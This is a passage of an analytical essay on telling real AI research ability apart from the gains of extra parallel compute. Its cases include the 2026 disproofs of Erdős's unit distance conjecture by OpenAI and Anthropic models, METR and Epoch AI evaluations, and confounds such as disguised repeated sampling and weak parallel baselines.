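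Ruthenis also asked for open-ended tasks that require research taste. An agent recreating a large program has to design its structure rather than just follow a list of steps. But the agent can consult the original program to settle any question about what the new one should do, and it can use the visible tests to see how much work remains. Those tests also make it possible for a run to last 19 days without supervision, whereas people had to check the agents' results on the NanoGPT speedrun.

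## The unit distance problem: an open question solved by a single model and by a wide search

A model working on an open mathematical problem has to judge its own progress, because it has no reference program to consult and no visible tests to pass. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946.

Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For five points, the maximum is seven pairs. Placing n points along a line at unit spacing gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n.

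A finer grid gives more pairs of points one unit apart. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* uses a grid with a spacing of 1/5 as an example. Two points are then one unit apart if they are a steps apart horizontally and b steps apart vertically, where a² + b² = 25. The solutions, such as (0, 5) and (3, 4), give each point away from the edge 12 neighbours at distance one. A spacing of 1/√65 gives 16 neighbours, and 1/√1105 gives 32. The number doubles because 65 is 5 × 13 and 1,105 is 5 × 13 × 17, and each new prime factor that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of neighbours. But a finer grid needs more points, or most of those neighbours will lie outside it.

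The best grids of this kind have about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The conjecture has two forms. The 1946 form, which Morrison states precisely in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, is that for some fixed C, the number of pairs never exceeds n^(1 + C/log log n) once n is large enough. The other form says the number is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) stands for any quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. This claim is weaker, so it is harder to refute.

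OpenAI's model refuted both. It proved that for infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. By July 2026 the best known value was about 0.0358, according to *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on the blog What's new. The best upper bound, from 1984, still allows an exponent of 4/3.

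### Why the new construction works

*What's new* explains the improvement with a rough calculation. Suppose the grid spacing comes from t primes of size about T. Each point then has about 2ᵗ neighbours, and the grid needs n points to contain them, where n is about Tᵗ. The number of neighbours is therefore about n^(log 2 / log T). The primes must be different, so using more of them means using larger ones. As n grows, log T grows too, and the extra exponent shrinks to zero.

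The new construction replaces whole numbers with the integers of a number field, a system that adds the roots of some equation to the fractions. A number in a field of degree D has D coordinates, so the field's integers form a D-dimensional grid, which the construction projects onto the plane. In the best case, each point has about 2^(Dt/2) neighbours in a grid of T^(Dt/2) points. The extra exponent is still log 2 / log T, but D can now grow while the primes stay the same, so the exponent no longer shrinks. It is hard to find fields of ever higher degree in which other losses do not cancel this gain. OpenAI's model found them using Golod–Shafarevich theory, a part of algebraic number theory from the 1960s.

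An exponent of 1.0358 overtakes Erdős's grid only when n has about 110 million digits, judging by the leading terms. Understanding AI shows a small arrangement of a similar kind with 1,345 points and 5,916 pairs at unit distance, while a square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632. A program that searched by counting such pairs would have ranked the grid higher. Unlike the agents on RE-Bench, which could watch their scores rise as they worked, the model had no score to guide it.

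### One model and its compute curve

OpenAI says the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not a system trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. The model had no scaffold to search through proof strategies. OpenAI was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems that included this one. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and published a shorter version, according to *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* by Alon, Bloom and colleagues.

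After verifying the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute. At the largest token budget, the internal model succeeded about half the time, according to Understanding AI. OpenAI's announcement refers only to "test-time compute", which could mean longer chains, more attempts or both. In *On LLM Math Capabilities*, Rybin (2026) takes each step along the compute axis to be a doubling of the number of reasoning tokens in a single chain, which, if right, would mean the curve shows returns to serial compute.

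Rybin also plotted the success rate that best-of-n would achieve with the same compute, and found that longer reasoning improved results faster. Two runs of half the length would match a long run that succeeds 50% of the time if each succeeded 29% of the time, and ten runs of a tenth of the length would match it if each succeeded 6.7% of the time. The long run is better only if the shorter runs succeed less often than that.

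This is better evidence for Ruthenis's second condition than the competition questions, because nobody knew the answer in advance. The calculated best-of-n curve also assumes a perfect verifier, which favours parallel compute. But the curve covers a single problem, which OpenAI chose because its model had already solved it, so it cannot show whether the serial advantage grows as problems get harder. Part of the advantage may also come from shorter chains running out of tokens before finishing the argument.

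The chain was probably much shorter than the billion tokens in Kokotajlo's hypothetical. OpenAI published a summary of about 120 pages. Rybin assumed that the original was 20 times as long and estimated it at one to two million tokens, which would cost at most $100 at $50 per million tokens. The factor of 20 is a guess, but even if it were ten times too low, the chain would be far shorter than a billion tokens.

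### What the chain of thought contains

Ruthenis had said that a success in mathematics would be persuasive if a sample of the chain of thought showed a strategic approach. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem* contains a good deal of strategic reasoning.

The model first looks for a loophole in the wording of the conjecture and finds none. It then tries combining many copies of a good arrangement, but this only dilutes the gain. Next it takes d unit vectors and uses all their possible sums as points. This gives 2ᵈ points and d·2ᵈ⁻¹ unit-distance pairs, far fewer than Erdős's grid. The failure leads the model to a more precise question, whether many unit vectors can lie in a grid with few dimensions and small coefficients. It tests later ideas, including roots of unity and powers of a single algebraic number, against that question.

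The model's most useful change of plan comes from an attempt to prove the conjecture. It writes that the coordinates of any arrangement can be algebraic numbers, but that their degree may be too large for the usual bounds to be useful. It then raises the possibility that the large degree is "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples", and begins to examine number fields more closely.

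Soon afterwards the model calculates that if a small prime splits completely in a field of high degree, the number of pairs would grow like n². It writes "That cannot be right", because the known upper bound of n^(4/3) rules this out, and looks for what it has overlooked. It concludes that it neglected the size of the numbers that generate the prime's factors. A tower of fields with bounded root discriminant (a measure of how thinly a field's integers are spread, adjusted for its degree) might limit this size. Such towers became a central part of the final proof, but at this point the model has no theorem that would complete the argument, and it moves on.

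A failed calculation shows the model which quantity to control, and the same quantity reappears many pages later. This differs from repeated guess and check, where each guess would be independent of the ones before. However, some of the chain's length comes from redoing old work. The calculation with sums of unit vectors appears three times in the first eleven pages, and the model repeatedly rejects the idea of combining copies.

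The published text is a rewritten summary, so it may be tidier than the original reasoning, and readers cannot tell from it whether the model's stated reasons were its real ones. Alon and colleagues trace the proof's crucial steps to earlier work by several groups of number theorists, and Understanding AI argues that the model combined existing techniques without inventing a new one. The combination was still far from obvious. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine mathematicians, had briefly considered a similar approach and dropped it because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail. He says in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that AIs can play "for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians.

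Choosing the direction was evidently a large part of the difficulty. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a researcher at the University of Michigan, found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture after a small hint. Ruthenis's limit on human attention is meant to exclude this kind of steering, and OpenAI's internal model found the direction without it.

### What Mythos proved

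Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic employees reported that their company's model Claude Mythos could solve the problem too. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, several isolated copies of an agent worked on the problem, and one copy then summarised their ideas and passed them to further copies, which again worked independently. The first stage was parallel compute, but the second built on it, so the search was wide with at least one serial step.

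*Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, a paper on Anthropic's website, gives the resulting proof. The proof refutes the 1946 form of the conjecture but not the weaker claim of n^(1+o(1)). *What's new* describes a simpler construction, also found with Mythos, that gives more unit-distance pairs, but fewer than OpenAI's.

| Construction | Number of pairs, for infinitely many n | Refutes the 1946 form | Refutes n^(1+o(1)) |
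|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's grid | n^(1 + c/log log n) | No | No |
| Paper on Anthropic's website | n^(1 + c·log log log n/log log n) | Yes | No |
| Simpler Mythos construction | n^(1 + c/log log log n) | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's construction | n^(1+δ) | Yes | Yes |

The value of c differs between rows, and the last row is the only one where the extra exponent stays above a fixed value as n grows. A computer has checked a one-page argument by L. Alpöge that uses the same kind of number field as the simpler construction. The accompanying notes, *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, state that this result is weaker than OpenAI's. According to The Decoder, Mythos reportedly also found OpenAI's solution, though it often took a different route.

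The proof on Anthropic's website follows a route that OpenAI's model had explored and left unfinished. Both use norm-one units, which are numbers that become vectors of length one in the plane. OpenAI's model calculated that a field of degree d could give about e^(d log log d) such vectors, while the 1946 conjecture allows only about e^(Cd). The argument needed a bound on the regulator, which measures how thinly the units are spread, and the model could not find one. The proof on the website establishes such a bound for a related family of fields, using theorems from 1981 and 2001.

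This case shows that separate searches can produce an original proof by following an idea that a single chain had dropped. It does not show that a wide search is better at finishing an argument, because the two companies used different models and the Anthropic team reported its result after OpenAI had announced that the conjecture was false. Most mathematicians had believed it was true, so learning that it was false would be a valuable hint if the prompts revealed it.

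### Later proofs and what developers disclosed

In September 2026, OpenAI said that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, in 88 hours (TechSpot, *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest*, 2026). If every agent ran the whole time, that would be 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for one agent. This was a wide search, but we can't tell from the number of agents how much of the work was parallel in the diagnostic's sense, since the agents may have shared their findings. The timeline is also in dispute. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports allegations from researchers at New York University and Anthropic that OpenAI took advantage of leaked research details.

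OpenAI took a very different approach for the 372 results it released in October. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that a single agent had produced almost all of them from a single prompt. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) estimate in *On mass-produced math* that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, which rules out a search with thousands of agents.

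A single agent may still use parallel compute, however. OpenAI has not published how its Pro models work, but Rybin thinks they run between 5 and 100 copies of an ordinary reasoning model and combine the results. If so, three hours of Pro compute could include many parallel chains. Only ten of the 372 results came with their prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, so it is hard to check how much of the work was serial.

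The model produced results on 9.3% of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted. If it had the same 9.3% chance on every problem, ten independent attempts at each would raise the share to about 62%. If it could reliably solve certain problems but had no chance on the rest, further attempts would add nothing. Rybin suspects that current models are closer to the second case, in which case solving the remaining problems would take longer work or a better model.

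Since original proofs have come from single runs as well as wide searches, a small serial advantage is weak evidence that a model cannot do research, and may even be a sign of ability. If a model solves a problem in half of its runs, at least one of two runs succeeds 75% of the time, and at least one of four succeeds 94% of the time. A run twice as long would have to succeed more than 75% of the time to show any serial advantage, and a run four times as long could beat four short runs by at most six percentage points. A weaker model that almost never succeeds in a short run has much more room to show a large serial advantage.

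## Research judgement: do models that work longer also choose better?

The diagnostic is useful only if models with a large serial advantage are also good researchers by some other measure. That measure has to cover choices, such as which question to study, which method to use and when to abandon an idea. Several organisations published evidence of this kind in the autumn of 2026, but none gave the same model different amounts of time and compared the quality of its choices.

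### Tasks with clear and unclear feedback

In METR's 20 November update to its time horizons, Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. On a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, public models have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were wrong by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

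A doubling of the time horizon also doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Today's horizons are well past 30 minutes, so recent doublings probably do reflect harder problems.

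METR also gave models some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning may explain part of why models do worse on these tasks than on coding. It works well when a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when choosing a research direction.

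The philosophy result also matters for parallel compute, because a model that scores arguments badly will gain little from choosing among ten of them.

However, models are improving at these tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR rates recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". A model could presumably clear this bar without being useful to METR's staff. Over the same year, AISI found that newer models could use larger token budgets. The two abilities therefore rose together, which is consistent with the diagnostic but only weak evidence for it, because almost every AI ability rose that year. Matt Putz of METR expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check.

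### Epoch AI's own work

Comparing models released at about the same time avoids some of this problem. Epoch AI has done this with tasks its staff carry out regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A model has to gather the context it needs and use tools, and Epoch AI judges the result by the standards it applies to human work. In October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65% on average.

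In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported results for six models, including the successors of those two. Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. None of the six met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. A model can evidently earn most of the points for a piece of work and still leave out something that a colleague would insist on.

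Hong found that on the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, struggled to pick out the key findings and relied on their first attempts. A model that keeps its first attempt gains nothing from more time, so its serial curve on such a task will be flat. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. If they judge their own drafts equally badly, writing ten drafts and choosing one won't help much either. Both curves could then be flat on work that the same model would keep improving for hours if it had a test suite.

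The 17-point gap between Fable and Astra loosely fits the diagnostic, since Fable also gained more than Astra from a longer time limit on the scientific coding tasks in *ScienceIDE*. But the comparison covers only one pair of models, the two studies may not have used the same versions, and Astra's curve was flat mainly because the model ended its work early. Stopping early could itself be a failure of judgement, since a researcher has to know when a result isn't good enough yet.

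### Better designs, weaker questions

Research judgement may consist of several abilities that improve at different rates. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model tried 15 times, and together they produced more than 260 usable proposals. The models received summaries of 22 papers by the political economist James Snyder as examples of good taste. PhD candidates and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which study would teach more about something important, assuming nobody yet knew the answer.

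Graders preferred the design of GPT-4's proposals to that of Snyder's only 9% of the time, but almost all of the leading models released since January 2026 have beaten Snyder on design. Early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which leaves many other explanations for any difference. The 2026 models looked for natural experiments, where an accident of law or timing decides who is affected. But graders still mostly rated the models' research questions as less important than Snyder's.

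The human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better, though. Hall and Myers suggest that question quality in political science may not be a stable enough target for a model. This is a problem for the diagnostic. If graders' preferences are close to random, using them to choose the best of 15 proposals is close to choosing at random, and 15 times as much thinking about one proposal would show no gain even if the proposal had improved.

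One way around the problem is to judge a research question by the results it produces. An experimenter could have a model choose a project by working for one hour, by working for 30 hours, or by writing 30 one-hour proposals and picking one. The same agent would then carry out every chosen project on the same budget. Differences in the results would come from the choice of project, because execution would be equally reliable in every condition. The experiment would work best in a field such as machine learning, where results arrive quickly and a computer can measure them.

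### How long a task OpenAI's agents can finish

Benchmarks leave out much of what makes research difficult, so the tasks that researchers give to agents are a useful check. OpenAI has published data on these tasks, using an automated classifier to estimate how long each would take a person and whether the agent succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the following shares of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

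| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

On these figures, the agents' 50% horizon in October was probably between two and three hours, or about a tenth of METR's highest figure.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is much larger. Naam used an index of benchmark scores to estimate where each company's models would fall on METR's scale, and compared these estimates with the companies' internal data. At 80% success, the benchmark horizon was 33 times the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. For the best models available in September, Naam extrapolates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. (METR's similar figure of 27 hours is for 50% success, so the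 match is a coincidence.) Naam also finds that the internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends suggest.

In an addendum, Naam takes up the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. If 15% of tasks can't be done at any length, and the agent has a constant chance of failure per hour on the rest, as in Ord's half-life model, it must succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. This makes its 80% horizon 3.7 times shorter than if every task were possible. If 19% of tasks are impossible, the horizon is 18 times shorter. The 50% horizon shrinks by only 23% in the first case and 30% in the second. A small share of impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap at 80%, but not the roughly tenfold gap at 50%.

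That tenfold gap is still a serious problem for inferring research ability from benchmark horizons, but poor judgement may not be the cause. EconoTimes reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code (the software that runs a finished model for its users). Such code is usually easy to test, so unclear feedback probably doesn't explain the low figure. Agents may lack knowledge of a company's own systems that its engineers take years to acquire.

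### Human attention per hour of agent work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) provides the closest thing to a direct measure of Ruthenis's third condition, the limit on human attention. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour, up from less than one before June.

At 3.1 to one, there are about 19 minutes of human work for each hour of agent work. Supervision averages at most that much, because people also spend time on work unrelated to the agents. For comparison, Kokotajlo's proposed milestone, in which a person talks to the system for 20 minutes a day, would allow 72 hours of agent work per human hour if the agent ran around the clock. The ratio is weak evidence of longer runs, though, because a researcher who runs four agents side by side for an hour adds four agent-hours, and OpenAI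 reports that such use is increasing.

Interventions are more informative. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one intervention. If the chance of needing help is constant per hour of human-equivalent work, and half of six-hour tasks need none, then a 40-hour task would need help 4.6 times on average, and only about 1% of such tasks would need none. Attention would grow in proportion to the length of the task, so the agent would fail the third condition. It would pass only if a 40-hour task needed about as many interventions as a six-hour one.

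The unassisted success rates are more favourable. In March, agents were 57% as likely to finish a task in the longer range as one in the shorter range, and by October they were 76% as likely, so length had become less of an obstacle. Some of this improvement may have come from researchers learning which long tasks to delegate and how to describe them.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, using an Epoch AI scheme that runs from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Agents were doing more of every type than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output tokens. That share somewhat exaggerates the division of labour, because a decision can take one sentence and the resulting code thousands of lines. But OpenAI also states that people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. It considers that it has built an "automated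 research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days, so the definition does not cover the ability that Ruthenis wanted to test.

METR measured human attention in the pilot in which people sped up a fine-tuning program. It randomly assigned participants to Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, and those with the newer model worked about 1.8 times as fast. Comparing two models avoids a problem METR had met before. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers declined to join an experiment that required them to do some tasks without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. They also found that reported hours become unreliable when a developer runs several agents at once.

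METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

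Speed-ups of this size require no research judgement from the model. If researchers spend half their time carrying out plans and AI reduces that time to zero, they work twice as fast while still making every decision themselves. A larger speed-up would require AI to make some of the decisions, or at least help people make them faster.

### Human research is parallel too

One objection to this approach is that human research is itself largely parallel. Thousands of groups pursue different ideas, most of which fail, and others adopt the few that succeed. If a scientific community makes progress this way, it seems unfair to say a model lacks research ability because it needs many attempts.

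Growth economics has a standard way to describe the returns to adding researchers. Charles Jones, in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), wrote the rate at which new ideas appear as

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ,

where A is the existing stock of ideas, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. The exponent λ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the penalty for working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find ideas twice as fast. If λ is less than 1, some of them duplicate one another's work, and doubling their number less than doubles the rate.

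If the number of researchers, L, is constant, the stock of ideas after T years depends only on the product L^λ · T, whatever the value of φ. Because λ is less than 1, doubling the time increases this product more than doubling the number of researchers does. It therefore takes T^(1/λ) researchers to achieve in one year what a single researcher would achieve in T years.

| Work to match | Researchers needed for one year, λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
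|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years by one person | 10 | 22 | 100 |
| 100 years by one person | 100 | 464 | 10,000 |

With λ at 0.5, parallel work takes ten times as much effort as serial work in the first row and 100 times as much in the second. At 0.75, the multiples are about 2.2 and 4.6. Whenever λ is below 1, the multiple grows with the size of the project, as Ruthenis's second condition requires. Human research can therefore employ many people in parallel and still have a growing serial advantage. If λ is close to 1, the advantage grows so slowly that "much faster" would be too strict a standard for any AI system.

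The researchers in Jones's model, however, all draw on the same stock of ideas, so each can start from what the others have found. Best-of-n attempts have no common stock, so they should do worse.

One reply to the objection is that long individual thought still sets the direction of research, even if many people then share the work. Andrew Wiles spent about seven years, mostly alone, on Fermat's Last Theorem before announcing a proof in 1993. He relied on other mathematicians' work, and began after Kenneth Ribet showed in 1986 that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves. But 84 people, each starting from scratch and working for one month, seem very unlikely to have found the proof. Choosing a direction was also the scarce ability in the unit distance problem, since GPT-5.5 could do the rest after a small hint.

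Jones's equation can't be used to confirm this reply, because it doesn't distinguish between one person working for ten years and ten people working for a year each, one after another. Both add the same amount to the stock of ideas if each person can write down everything the next one needs. A researcher's sense of which approaches are promising may be hard to write down, and if so, a long individual career is worth more than the equation implies. Language models also lose something when they have to rely on written notes. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra did much better when it kept its internal reasoning than when it had only its own notes.

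## How a system could pass without the ability, and controls against it

A large serial advantage is evidence of research ability only if nothing simpler produced it. Careful execution can produce one, as the running-sum task showed, and so can collecting unrelated improvements. A long chain may also amount to repeated sampling, the system may have learned a ready-made search routine in training, or the experimenter may have accidentally handicapped the parallel attempts. A capable system can also fail the test, because many systems mix serial and parallel compute and the experimenter may mislabel the mixture.

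### Repeated sampling inside one chain

A model can write a candidate answer, check it, discard it and start again, all in one chain of thought. Suppose each candidate takes 2,000 tokens and is right 1% of the time, and the model always recognises a right answer. A chain of 200,000 tokens has room for 100 candidates, so it succeeds about 63% of the time. The success rate rises with chain length even though the hundredth candidate is no more likely to be right than the first. Ruthenis worried about this kind of loop and expected the comparison with parallel compute to expose it.

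The comparison can detect the loop only if the parallel attempts get an equally good checker. If 5% of the candidates share one wrong answer and the other errors all differ, a majority vote over 100 separate candidates is right less than 5% of the time, compared with 63% for the chain. With 1,000 candidates, the vote is almost never right and the chain almost always is. The serial advantage therefore grows with the budget, which meets the second condition, even though the advantage comes entirely from the checker.

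The shape of the serial curve doesn't reveal the loop either. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, o1's accuracy on the AIME rises in a nearly straight line, from around 20% to around 80%, over roughly a hundredfold increase in test-time compute. A simple model of best-of-n gives much the same line. Take 100 questions in order of difficulty, and let the chance that one attempt solves question i be

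p(i) = 1 / (1 + exp(k(i − m))),

where m marks the question that the model solves half of the time and k sets how sharply success falls off. Assume that a perfect checker picks out any right answer, and choose m so that a single attempt solves 20 questions on average. With k = 0.08, ten attempts solve 52 questions and 100 attempts solve 80.

Other processes produce the same line as sampling, so this match doesn't mean that o1 was sampling. The agent that only adds up numbers produced a straight line without any sampling. A steeper line would also be inconclusive, because brute force would produce a slope several times steeper if a system could split each question into subtasks and check each one separately.

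Averaging over tasks hides how gains arise in long agent runs, as it does in repeated sampling. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) tracked five models through 12-hour runs on 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics and other fields. Scores on individual tasks stayed flat for hours, jumped suddenly or fell back, but their average followed a smooth S-shaped curve almost perfectly.

A better test is to predict the long run from short ones. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, gave four models 57 olympiad problems and measured compute in blocks of 200,000 output tokens. They ran 24 separate one-block attempts at each problem and used the results to predict how often a single run of up to eight blocks would solve a problem if each extra block helped exactly as much as a fresh attempt. The prediction was typically wrong by only 2.4 solved runs out of 171 for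 GPT-5.5, and by 4.0 for GPT-5.4. Both models spent the extra blocks criticising and revising their proofs, which on average helped about as much as starting again would have.

### Long runs that only finish what they start

The same prediction was less accurate for Claude Opus 4.8, with a typical error of 7.2 runs. Hasan and colleagues explain the difference by dividing a proof into discovery (finding a workable strategy) and execution (turning that strategy into a complete proof). If execution takes a while, a long run has an advantage even when the model learns nothing from its failed ideas.

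Suppose a model has a 2% chance of finding a workable idea in each block, however many ideas have already failed. Once it finds one, it has a 25% chance of finishing the proof by the end of that block, 50% by the end of the next and 75% by the end of the third, and it always finishes by the end of the fourth. Eight separate one-block attempts succeed 3.9% of the time, because most workable ideas arrive with too few tokens left to finish the proof. One eight-block run succeeds 12.3% of the time. One-block attempts need 2.5 times as much compute to match a four-block run and 3.3 times as much to match an eight-block run. This multiple levels off at about four for longer runs, but an experimenter who stopped at eight blocks would see it still growing and might assume that it would continue to grow.

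Hasan and colleagues measured execution separately by giving the models a sketch of a correct strategy in at most 25 words. GPT-5.5 then finished 162 of 171 proofs within one block and 168 within eight, so its execution had little room to improve. Opus 4.8 finished 113 within one block and 153 within eight. When the forecast included this improvement but still assumed that Opus found ideas at a constant rate, its error for Opus fell from 7.2 runs to 2.9. Much of Opus's gain from longer runs therefore probably came from completing proofs rather than from choosing better strategies after earlier ones failed.

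### When the agent can see its score

When a system can see its score, repeated sampling can also pass for one long run, as on RE-Bench. The obvious control is to hide the score. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) does this for 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. An agent can test its work on the examples it receives, but it is scored on hidden cases.

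Hiding the score weakens disguised sampling but doesn't eliminate it, because an agent can still make many attempts and use the provided examples as a reasonable guide to which is best. For each of 14 models, Cole and colleagues took eight attempts and picked the one that did best on the provided examples. Its hidden score was 6.4 points higher than that of a random attempt, about half the gain from picking by hidden score.

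Scores on the provided examples are a poor guide to how good a solution is. Solutions scored 18 points higher on the examples than on the hidden cases, so a curve drawn from the example scores would exaggerate the agent's progress, as lucky timings did on the NanoGPT speedrun. On one task, detecting faults in unfamiliar machines, every solution scored perfectly on the examples. Tasks like this are the most useful for the diagnostic, because repeated sampling does not help when the agent cannot rank its attempts.

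### Weak parallel baselines

Anything that makes the separate attempts worse also makes the long run look better by comparison. A poor rule for choosing among the attempts can do this, and so can unequal prompts. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested a program-search system called ShinkaEvolve on the problem of packing circles into a square. With its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, the system reached its published result in all three runs, but without the hints it did so in only one of three. If only one side of a comparison gets such hints, they could explain the difference in results.

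Training can also weaken returns to parallel compute. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) found in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* that reinforcement learning made a small model more accurate on its first attempt but less effective at repeated sampling, perhaps because its attempts had become more alike. Near-identical attempts waste most of a parallel budget. Training could therefore make a model appear to gain a serial advantage without making it any better at using a long chain of reasoning.

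Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, controlled for how the final answer is chosen by applying the same selection rule to serial and parallel sampling. In the basic comparison, the serial method submitted its last answer, while the parallel method chose one by majority vote or a set of tests. Parallel sampling scored higher on mathematics and programming questions. Choosing among the serial answers in the same way narrowed the gap in some cases but didn't close it, and on programming questions a stronger set of tests widened it again. A perfect checker benefits the method whose answers vary more, which here was parallel sampling.

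However, Gu and colleagues matched the number of answers, not the number of tokens. When the models could see their earlier answers, they wrote much less before giving the next one, and some answers repeated the previous one word for word. Part of the parallel lead therefore came from using more compute.

### Search routines from training

A model can also learn a search procedure in training and then follow it for as long as the test lasts. Qin and colleagues demonstrated this with two games, Sudoku and CountDown, in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. They trained one model on depth-first searches, including the wrong turns, and another only on correct solutions. The first model searched in a single chain, while the second made many separate attempts. With the same amount of computation, the single chain did better on Sudoku but worse on CountDown.

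The result seems to depend largely on the routine that the training data supplied. The Sudoku searches used seven strategies that human players use and solved 98% of the puzzles, while the CountDown searches solved 57%. On CountDown, the trained model tended to make many mistakes on the same questions as the original search. The Sudoku model has only 38 million parameters, and its serial advantage is better evidence of the ability of the people who wrote the search than of the model's own ability.

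Qin and colleagues' chains were at most 4,096 tokens long, the length of the models' context. A test that stops at the length a model has practised can't show whether the model could keep going. The experimenter has to use budgets several times longer than any likely training example, and problems that need a different procedure. Both are hard to guarantee for a commercial model, because developers rarely publish their training tasks. Hasan and colleagues took 35 of their problems from olympiads held in 2026, which makes it less likely that the models had seen the answers, but olympiad problems require familiar methods.

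### Systems that mix both kinds of compute

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs, doesn't fit either category. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to vary them, and scores the results automatically. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) explains that the system puts good earlier programs into later prompts and evaluates many new ones in parallel. A successful program can therefore come from a long series of earlier programs, each an improvement on the last.

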